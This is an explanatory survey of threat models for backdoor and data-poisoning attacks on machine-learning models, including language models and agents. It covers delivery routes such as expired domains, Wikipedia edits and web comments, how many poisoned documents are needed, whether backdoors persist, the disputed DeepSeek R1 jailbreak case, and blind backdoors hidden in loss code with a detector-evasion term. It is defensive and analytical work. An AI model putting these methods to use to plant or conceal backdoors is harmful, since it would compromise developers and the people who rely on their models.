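# Threat models for training-time backdoor attacks: control of data, control of training code, and the exclusion of adaptive attacks

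## What a backdoor is and what a threat model has to specify

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen feature, called the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or a wider context, and without it the model works as its users expect. The first backdoor attacks on deep neural networks date from 2017. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the best known, BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues got an image classifier to label a stop sign with a small yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

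A backdoor attacker needs access during training, to plant the behaviour, and again later, to present the trigger to the finished model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. An attacker using adversarial examples, by contrast, perturbs inputs to fool a model and need not have tampered with its training.

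The attacker has to interfere during training, so how well a defence works depends on how accurately its designers assumed the attacker would do this. For example, a filter that catches doctored photographs in a training set doesn't help a company that buys a finished model and never sees the photographs. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see and do.

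### Poison rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

As a typical example, suppose a developer trains a classifier on 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, 5,000 of each. An attacker gains access to 500 of them, none showing a truck, pastes a small yellow square into the corner of each, and changes its label to "truck". The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered, here 500 out of 50,000, or 1%.

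Afterwards, a tester who knows about the attack takes two measurements on 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 of each kind. The first is clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Say the model labels 9,380 of the photographs correctly, or 93.8%, compared with 94.0% for a model trained on the untouched photographs. The second is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. To measure it, the tester pastes the yellow square onto the 9,000 photographs that do not show trucks. The model labels 8,730 of them "truck", so the attack success rate is 97%.

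The second count excludes the 1,000 real trucks because including them would make an innocent model appear to have a backdoor. A model that ignored the yellow square would still label about 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs "truck", which would count as a 10% success rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves the target class out of its definition, while the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set. The difference matters little when the reported rate is 97%, but it matters a lot when a defence paper reports reducing the rate to 8%.

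Poison rates also need a stated denominator, which can be the whole training set or a single class. Guo and colleagues define both rates. In the example, the "truck" class now holds 5,500 photographs, of which 500, or 9.1%, are poisoned. A defender who searches class by class therefore faces a poisoned share in that class about nine times the overall rate.

Two early attacks, both from 2017, poisoned very different shares of their training data. Guo and colleagues report that BadNets poisoned a tenth of the training set in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean data fell by 0.17%. Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with a pair of black-framed glasses as the trigger and passed 90% success with roughly one poisoned example in ten thousand. The share matters for defence because, as Vassilev and colleagues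 note, filters on training data work better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it.

The developer in the example can measure clean accuracy but will find nothing wrong, because a drop of 0.2 points looks like ordinary variation between training runs. The developer cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. Researchers can, because they planted the backdoor themselves. They judge a defence by measuring both numbers again after applying it. The attack success rate should fall to nearly zero, and clean accuracy should hardly change. But this tests the defence only against the trigger and attack they chose.

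The attacker in the example changed labels, which makes it dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct, so the attacker would have to alter photographs of actual trucks. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but Vassilev and colleagues consider them more realistic because the attacker often cannot reach the labelling process. They give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform but antivirus software labels it. A human checker can also easily spot mislabelled pictures. Guo and colleagues observe that dirty-label attacks by outsiders usually rest on the assumption that nobody is checking.

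### Where an attacker can get in

Training is a search for the weights, the model's adjustable numbers, that make its total error small. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its label, f the model and L the loss, a formula that scores how wrong each answer is. Nearly everything in that line is a place where an attacker may have access.

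The examples and labels come from the web, from users or from paid annotators. The loss and the structure of f are defined in code, much of which the developer did not write, and someone who can rewrite the loss can attack the model without changing any stored example. The settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, do not appear in the formula but affect the search. So do the random seeds, which determine the order of the examples, among other things. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that makes the model worse on chosen classes by manipulating only the randomness in dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The starting weights may be random numbers, but often they come from a model that someone else has already trained.

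A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and a final model. An attacker who can edit either does not need to alter the training data. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such tampering bypasses any cleaning of the data and may leave no sign in it.

### The parts of a threat model

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, describes both the attacker and the defender by goal, knowledge and capability.

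A backdoor attacker wants the model to misbehave on triggered inputs and behave well on all others, since a model with visibly poor accuracy would never be deployed. For a classifier, the misbehaviour is usually predicting one chosen label. For a language model, it could be writing insecure code or complying with any harmful request that contains a certain word, so the researcher also has to define success before reporting a success rate. The goal should also be one the attacker can achieve in practice. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2022) objects that some published triggers are precise changes to an entire input, which the cameras and other sensors in the most sensitive systems could never record, and concludes that nobody could activate such a backdoor in the field.

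Knowledge covers the training data, the model and its training algorithm, and sometimes the test inputs. An attacker who knows everything is usually called "white-box", one who knows little or nothing "black-box", and anyone in between "grey-box". Definitions of these terms vary. NIST's definitions, from Vassilev and colleagues, describe only what the attacker knows. *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), uses "white-box" for full access to the data, the training process and the weights, and applies the term to both attackers and defenders. A contributor of photographs who has read the developer's published code and settings is close to white-box by NIST's definition but far from it by *SoK*'s. It is therefore safer to state knowledge and capability separately.

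A threat model has to specify the attacker's capability, meaning what the attacker can change and how much of it. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% of the training set as a small amount of poison. That may be fair for a hospital's collection of a few thousand scans, but 10% of a dataset scraped from the whole web is an enormous quantity. *Mithridates* (2023), which introduces a method for auditing how well a training pipeline resists backdoors, notes that social-media moderation and per-source quotas make a large share of the data hard for an attacker to control. Its threat model also makes clear which attacks it excludes. The attacker controls part of the training data, and attacks on the supply chain or the training infrastructure are out of scope.

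A threat model also has to specify what the defender has. Cinà and colleagues ask whether the defender has the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's weights. The clean set is easy to overlook, but many defences could not run without one. Abad and colleagues say the literature typically assumes that the defender holds a trusted set of benign samples. Someone had to collect those samples, so a threat model ought to explain why the attacker could not reach them.

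The stage at which a defence can act depends on what the defender has access to. A pre-training-stage defence works on the data before training starts, for instance by removing suspicious examples. (Here "pre-training" means before any training, not a language model's first and longest round of training.) An in-training defence changes the training process to reduce the influence of poisoned examples, so the defender must be the one doing the training. A post-training defence takes the finished model and looks for a backdoor, or tries to remove one by pruning or retraining. Filters that check each input while the model is in use can also be classed as post-training defences, because they need nothing from the training run.

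### Full and partial control, and NIST's list of capabilities

Guo and colleagues sort attackers by a single question, whether the attacker controls the whole of training or only part of it.

Under full control, the attacker trains the model, typically as an outside firm that a customer has paid. This attacker knows every detail and can poison data, change labels, choose the settings and write a special loss. The customer can act only after receiving the model, by examining it or checking its inputs. Under partial control, someone honest trains the model, and the attacker interferes with data collection and perhaps with the labels. The attacker may still know the model's architecture and settings. The defender has the training data, and so can inspect it, only under partial control.

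Published accounts disagree on which of these is normal. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023), a survey of attacks on language models, finds that most of the literature adopts the threat model of BadNets, in which the attacker has full access to the training samples and controls the training procedure. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) cites the same BadNets paper for the "commonly used" threat model, but describes an attacker who alters some of the data and knows nothing about how the victim trains. Both readings have some basis. Goldblum and colleagues explain that Gu and colleagues demonstrated BadNets with the attacker as trainer, and that Chen and colleagues then showed that the method works without access to training and with far fewer poisoned examples. The method itself changes only the data, although the original scenario also gave the attacker control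 of training. A defence paper that says it "follows the BadNets threat model" therefore leaves unclear which attacker it defends against.

Another objection is that full control gives the attacker too much power. *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* calls the worst-case settings ill-posed, partly because they assume a helpless defender with no say over data collection. This objection is fair when a developer gathers its own data and tracks who contributed it. It is much weaker when someone downloads a model from a stranger, because that person has no say over how the training data was collected.

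The bigger problem with two categories is that some attackers fit neither. The maintainer of a training library has code running on every batch of data but is not the trainer, and the developer who uses the library still holds the data and the resulting model. Guo and colleagues also exclude attacks that edit a model's weights or architecture directly, which they consider inflexible and of limited interest. That judgement is harder to defend now that developers commonly build on third-party models.

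NIST's taxonomy breaks control into pieces. For predictive AI, meaning models that output labels or numbers, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training samples.
- Label limit: the attacker has no control over the labels. (This is a restriction more than a capability. It separates clean-label from ordinary poisoning.)
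- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters.
- Source code control: the attacker modifies the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator or third-party libraries.
- Testing data control: the attacker alters inputs to the finished model, which is how a trigger gets in.
- Query access: the attacker sends inputs to the model and sees the answers.

In these terms, full control as Guo and colleagues define it combines control of the training data, source code and model, with no label limit. Partial control is control of the training data, with or without the label limit. The library maintainer, who did not fit their scheme, has source code control and possibly nothing else. According to NIST, mitigating attacks in which the adversary might control the training code or the settings "remains challenging", and formally verifying such programs is difficult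 because training is inherently random.

The same document's list for generative AI, which includes language models, drops source code control and names only four capabilities: training data control, model control, query access, and control of the outside resources a model reads while running. Yet the chapter on generative AI also warns that these systems inherit the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, including third-party dependencies. A threat model for a language model based on this list alone would again leave out the library maintainer. Neither list covers the defender, so that half of the threat model has to come from another source.

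### Four attackers

From here on, the test cases are four attackers with different kinds of access. The first contributes to a public data source, as in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), where the attacker publishes poisoned code in public repositories and waits for developers to train models on it. The others are a maintainer of a training library, a supplier of a finished model, and an employee of the model developer.

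| Attacker | Can see | Can change | Can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a public data source | Public data and published research; usually not the final dataset or the settings | Their own examples, and sometimes the labels | Poisoned data, on a substitute model they train themselves |
| Maintainer of a training library | The library's code; not necessarily the developer's data or finished model | Code that handles the data, computes the loss or draws random numbers | The altered library, on their own data and models |
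| Supplier of a finished model | Everything about how the model came to be; not the buyer's private checks | Data, labels, code, settings and weights, up to delivery | The exact model they will deliver, against every published defence |
| Employee of the developer | Whatever the job gives access to, possibly including the defences in use | Data, code or weights, within their permissions and past their colleagues' review | Possibly the real model against the real defences |

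This report will call the contributor a data-only attacker, meaning someone who can only add or alter some training examples. The maintainer is a training-code attacker, who can change the software that trains the model and may or may not see the data and the resulting model. The employee is an insider, who has legitimate access to the developer's data, code, infrastructure or weights. A supply-chain attacker is anyone outside the organisation who supplies a component it uses. The model supplier is the clearest example, but the maintainer is also one, as is a contributor whose dataset the developer takes whole. The labels overlap, so an employee who edits the training code is both an insider and a training-code attacker. A threat model therefore has to state what the attacker can access, because a job title or label doesn't fully specify it.

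The last column of the table gets the least attention in published threat models and may matter most. A contributor who has to guess at the developer's model releases the poisoned data without knowing whether the attack will work. A supplier can test the model against a published defence and keep changing the backdoor until the defence no longer detects it, all before the buyer sees the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as attacker knowledge, and their white-box category includes attackers who know which mitigations are in place. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence, limited only by the stated threat model. An attack is non-adaptive if the attacker, or the researcher standing in for the attacker, fixes it without regard to the defence it will face.

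## Attackers who control only a data source

A contributor to a public data source has the least access of the four attackers, but almost anyone can become one by posting on the web. The attacker publishes altered examples where a developer is likely to collect them. The developer collects them with other data and filters the collection. The model then learns during ordinary training to connect the trigger with the behaviour, with no further help from the attacker. Once the model is in use, someone presents the trigger.

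The person who triggers a backdoor need not be the attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) mixed poisoned documents into web text, trained language models from scratch on the mixture, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. When triggered, the agents would download a script from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to leave it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Employees of that company use such paths all the time, so they would set off the backdoor themselves.

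### The attacker's part of the training objective

Suppose a training set has N examples and the attacker has altered m of them. The total error that training tries to make small then splits into two sums:

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x′ⱼ; θ), y′ⱼ)

Here i runs over the N − m clean examples and j over the m altered ones. The attacker chooses the inputs x′ⱼ and sometimes the labels y′ⱼ. Everything else belongs to the developer: the whole first sum, the loss L, the model f and the procedure that searches for the weights θ. Dividing by N turns the objective into

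(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean examples) + ε × (average loss on altered examples)

where ε = m/N is the poison rate. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attacker's examples carry a thousandth of the weight.

Such a small weight can be enough because the clean examples hardly ever contain the trigger. The first sum is therefore almost the same whatever the model does when the trigger appears, and training can lower the second sum while barely raising the first. Clean accuracy barely changes for the same reason. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) uses the same weighted objective to study ordinary model quality, but does not measure backdoors. It proves that if the losses are smooth and the clean data has a well-defined best solution, poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε but raises the clean loss only in proportion to ε², because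 the clean loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Under this rule, cutting the poison rate by a factor of ten cuts the damage by a factor of a hundred. In the paper's training runs, the damage followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, so the rule is only a rough guide to real language models.

Clean examples can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes leaves a model with no backdoor, while adding clean examples of the same task and format produces a reliable one. If every example shows the bad behaviour, the data doesn't distinguish a behaviour tied to the trigger from one tied to the task in general. Clean examples provide that distinction by showing the task without the trigger or the bad behaviour. A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison,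 and checking examples one at a time can underestimate their combined effect.

### What dirty-label and clean-label poisoning require

In the yellow square example, dirty-label poisoning works only if the developer accepts contributors' labels without checking them. A clean-label attacker needs access only to the pictures, but the attack is harder. A photograph of a real truck already shows wheels and a cab, which are enough to predict "truck", so learning to use the square would barely improve the model's predictions during training. The attacker has to make those features less useful or supply more examples.

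Datasets of captioned web images fall in between. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can replace the image at a web address but not its caption, which the dataset's publisher has already fixed. This restriction resembles the "label limit" in NIST's list, but the attacker can still create a mislabelled example by choosing an address that already has the caption they want and putting a different image there. A threat model should therefore state separately whether the attacker can edit labels and whether the labels are correct.

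A language model's first round of training has no separate labels. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, so each token serves as the label for that text. Whoever writes a document therefore supplies both the inputs and the labels, without an annotator. Supervised fine-tuning does use separate labels, because each example pairs a request with an answer for the model to imitate.

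An attacker can teach a model an unwanted behaviour that never appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation method to construct text that taught a language model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither occurred in the training set. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. They intended the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but the result also suggests that a filter that searches for the unwanted behaviour could miss this kind of poisoning.

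### What the attacker does not know

The attacker that Hu and colleagues describe does not know the model's architecture, how it splits text into tokens, the mix of clean data, the optimisation settings, or the finished agent's chat format and instructions. A real attacker would also have to guess which pages the developer collects, which filters they pass through and what training comes later.

Not knowing the agent's chat format can badly weaken one kind of poison while hardly affecting another. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds. The first imitated conversations in which the agent obeys the trigger. Since the attacker cannot know the real chat format, they wrote these conversations in 32 public formats and left out the one the agent would use. In their largest model, with the file-path trigger, this poison succeeded on 3.2% of prompts. The second kind stated the rule in ordinary prose,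 as if documenting how some system works, and succeeded on 92.7%. A defence that assumes poison looks like a chat transcript would miss this more effective kind.

How much the attacker has to guess also depends on what the developer publishes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that builders of open datasets publish their sources and filtering tools, and in their threat model the attacker can run those tools while preparing the poison. The attacker can also train a small substitute model and design the data to evade a published defence.

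Unlike a supplier, a contributor cannot test the actual trained model before its release. The contributor has to wait, perhaps for months, and then test it from the outside like any other user. As Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the attacker commits to the poisoned examples first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

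### Getting altered examples into a dataset

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could modify the training set. Carlini and colleagues asked whether that was realistic for the large datasets of the time. Their first attack exploits how publishers distribute image collections. LAION-400M, for instance, is a list of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change after the publisher lists it, and anyone can buy an expired domain name. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

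An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can poison it only for people who still download the pictures. To check whether people do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served an error page in place of every picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own machines, replacing 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The simulated attack targeted particular images and used no trigger, so this figure is not a success rate for backdoors.

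Their second attack targets the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. From the timing of past snapshots and corrections, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below that figure. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the domain attack, and found none.

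These figures are for 2022 and 2023. Six of the ten datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a picture. Checking the hashes also rejects usable pictures, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. In one collection of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

Wikipedia's share of training data can also vary greatly between datasets. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, calculated that the Wikipedia attack could reach 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that data. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of documents. The two Wikipedia shares are measured in different units,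 so the comparison is loose, but an attacker who wants to reach a large share of the data now needs access to the wider web.

Graf and colleagues studied one way to do that, through comment sections, and estimated the chance that a comment survives each stage between the web page and the training set:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
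| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and simulated the comments instead of posting any. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Only about 6,300 of those would have a comment section to post in. Automated tools could easily post that many comments, although sites may block bots in ways the simulation could not detect, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they do not work for this attack because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load.

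### How many poisoned documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose experiments changed how researchers state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs. They trained models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and were trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Larger models received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that by a well-known rule gets the most from a given amount of computation. They trained 72 models in total, including runs with half or double the usual amount of text and three repetitions of each configuration.

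Souly and colleagues found that the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That was 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage, an attacker who succeeded against the smaller model with 250 documents would have needed about 5,400 against the larger one. At the 0.1% that earlier studies assumed, the larger model would have required about 155,000. If the required number is fixed, a larger training set adds no protection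 and gives the attacker more places to publish.

A count also gives a better idea of what a filter achieves. If 250 poisoned documents have to get through and a filter catches 99% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 25,000. The attack is still possible but takes a hundred times as many documents, and whether that is enough protection depends on how hard it is to place each one.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with other behaviours. One trigger made a model switch from English to German. Another made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training updates that include poison, which would explain why poisoned examples were less efficient when each update contained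 many of them.

Not every backdoor can be implanted with 250 documents. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuned agents that make hidden calls to software tools, supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but it found that a larger number was needed. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Hu and colleagues needed far more to produce an agent that still runs the attacker's commands after all its later training. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, their largest model did so on only 1.4% of prompts, and their main results used about 500,000 documents. Gibberish may be about the easiest behaviour to implant, since the output only has to be incoherent.

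The other difficulty is that the estimates of delivery and dose come from different experiments. Graf and colleagues combined their delivery estimate of 0.13% with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents to argue that comment poisoning is feasible. But their simulated comments averaged 37.5 words of natural-sounding questions and answers, whereas the 250 documents were much longer and consisted largely of random tokens. Graf and colleagues also found that using a language model to rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do, removes gibberish poison but preserves about two-thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's opinions. None of these experiments tracked the same text from a public web page to a working backdoor in a finished model.

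### Public pre-training data and private post-training data

Developers first pre-train a language model on more text than anyone could read, mostly from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, usually through supervised fine-tuning followed by training on people's preferences between answers or on automatically scored tasks. Post-training uses much less data, which companies often keep secret and check by hand. Zhang and colleagues say they study pre-training because an outsider has less chance of poisoning post-training data, even though poison there is more potent.

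This division has exceptions. Some developers fine-tune on public datasets, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could be among the contractors who write fine-tuning data (or among the developer's own staff, who belong with insiders). An anonymous contributor to the web, though, can mainly poison only the pre-training data, and the effect must then persist through every later stage of training on data the attacker has never seen.

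Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues had tested whether such attacks survive a year earlier, using models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it reveal its prompt, and the third made it favour a particular product or false claim without any trigger. The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

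The gibberish backdoor lasted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about one million poisoned tokens. That is only two or three times as many as Souly and colleagues used, so their backdoor would plausibly survive too, although the two groups wrote their poisoned documents differently.

Hu and colleagues later got different results when they put their models through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. With the file-path trigger, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so if every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce these figures. This measure makes sense for an agent that will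 encounter the trigger many times, but it isn't comparable with attack success rates from single attempts. With the rare-string trigger, the figure after reinforcement learning was 10.5%.

Graf and colleagues found much less persistence. They used 0.1% poison to make models favour one company over a rival, again without a trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and by only 2.6 points afterwards. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with the file-path trigger, where success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. The studies tested different behaviours, with different wording and mostly different model sizes, so they don't directly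 contradict each other. But it isn't safe to extend either trend to commercial models, which are far larger than any of these.

Poison planted during fine-tuning gives equally mixed results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training disabled such a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that clean training can also strengthen one. The backdoor was almost inactive at first, but it led the model to correct answers, so reinforcement learning rewarded it. A lower dose of poison did not take hold. The effect of later training seems to depend on whether it penalises the backdoor behaviour, rewards it or does neither. For example, a file path that makes an agent run an extra command may never come up in post-training, whereas safety training directly targets harmful requests.

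### The DeepSeek R1 case

People often cite a jailbreak of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as proof that such an attack has already succeeded against a commercial model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous author of jailbreaks, keeps a public code repository of them covering more than 25 models. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) describes a prompt that got R1 to drop its safeguards by telling it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself. According to the post, the prompt worked without a live internet connection.

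The post shows that R1 complied with a prompt that named Pliny. Figueroa and Pliny infer that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository and that this text had created the trigger. They call the case confirmed, but they confirmed only that the prompt worked. They do not report finding the repository in DeepSeek's training data, and they do not compare R1's answers with its answers when the prompt names somebody else.

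That comparison matters because R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway. A few days earlier, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) had reported on a test in which DeepSeek's safeguards failed every time. If nearly any jailbreak works, the success of one that mentions Pliny is little evidence that the name had an effect. The model's training data might also have included news stories and social media posts about Pliny, and the model might then have played the part the prompt asked for. In that case the training data did contribute, but only by giving the model the knowledge to play that part.

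A live search can produce the same effect without poisoned training data. In a similar episode covered by The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny got Qwen, another Chinese model, to recite obscene lyrics. Some observers attributed this to poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher at Cato Networks, thought the model had found Pliny's text online through its search tool and followed it. For R1, the post's statement that the prompt worked offline counts against this explanation.

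The experiments on persistence also cast doubt on the claim about R1. The claimed backdoor switches off refusals, and this is the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues could not make survive post-training, even when they poisoned 0.1% of the data. A single repository would be a tiny fraction of a commercial training set. These experiments don't rule out the claim, because the models were much smaller than R1 and were trained on less data.

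R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can test the claim. They would run R1 offline on a fixed set of harmful requests and measure how often it complies when the prompt includes Pliny's name, an invented name, or no name. A large difference in compliance between Pliny's name and the invented name would show that the name matters. To link that effect to the repository, they would need to search the training data or compare R1 with a similar model trained without the repository.

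Accounts of this case do not always include the caveats. In *AI Integrity*, a report for US policymakers, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by placing malicious text in public code repositories. They use this as their example of attacks that are "already occurring in the wild", and cite the post by Figueroa and Pliny as the source.

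## Attackers who can change the training code

An attacker who contributes to a public data source has to get altered examples past the developer's filters, and the developer can search the dataset for them afterwards. An attacker who maintains a training library avoids both problems, because the library's code can create altered examples in memory during training and then discard them, so the stored dataset stays clean.

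Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, built an attack that changes only the code that computes the loss. The rest of the program stays the same, including the optimiser, which adjusts the weights. The attacker knows the general task, such as labelling photographs, and the types of model people use for it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker doesn't see the training data, the settings, the training run or the finished model.

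An attacker can hide changes in the loss computation because the code around the formula is long, even though the formula itself is often short. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found many separate loss computations for different tasks and models in three popular libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The libraries' automated tests checked only the shape of the result, meaning the number and arrangement of its values, and ignored the values themselves. Attackers can get altered code into such a library through a compromised package, and *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that developers often install trusted packages without a thorough review.

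### The combined loss

In normal training, the loss scores the model's answers on the developer's examples. The altered code also copies some of those examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and scores the model on them. It then passes the optimiser a single number:

L = α₀ L_main + α₁ L_backdoor + α₂ L_evasion

The optional last term penalises the model for signs of a backdoor that a particular detector would pick up. The weights α₀, α₁ and α₂ are non-negative and sum to 1. For an attacker who controls only the data, the backdoor's share of the objective equals the poison rate, which might be 0.001. Here the attacker's code sets that share directly, even though the stored dataset contains no poisoned examples.

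Choosing these weights is difficult because the two tasks conflict. A photograph of a dog with the trigger should get the label "dog" for the main task and the attacker's label for the backdoor task. If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, clean accuracy falls and the developer notices. An attacker who runs the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to fix them before releasing the code, without seeing the data and model they depend on.

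Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code choose the weights during training. They used the multiple gradient descent algorithm, an existing method for training one model on several tasks. Each loss has a gradient g, which gives the direction and steepness of its change as the model's weights change. The method chooses the α values that minimise

‖α₀ g₀ + α₁ g₁ + α₂ g₂‖²

Unless this minimum is zero, a small enough step against the combined gradient lowers all the losses. The method also stops a loss with a steep gradient from dominating the others. For example, if two losses have gradients at right angles with lengths 1 and 3, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively.

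The benefit of choosing the weights during training is less clear than the argument for it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared this method with fixed weights on a model that reads two-digit numbers, using one trigger that makes the model add the digits and another that makes it multiply them. With fixed weights of one third each, the model read 94.5% of ordinary numbers correctly, and the two backdoors worked 93% to 94% of the time. With weights chosen during training, accuracy on ordinary numbers rose to 96.0% and the backdoors worked about 95% of the time. A clean model read 95.8% of ordinary numbers correctly. The gain on ordinary numbers is 1.6 points, although the paper's text reports 3 or more. Fixed weights worked fairly well on this task, but a blind attacker could not have known that in advance.

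### What the blind attack achieved

The largest experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The backdoor made the model label any photograph with the trigger as "hen". Other experiments gave the model an entirely different hidden task. Each pair in the table gives the figure for a model without the backdoor, followed by the figure for a model with it.

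| Main task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
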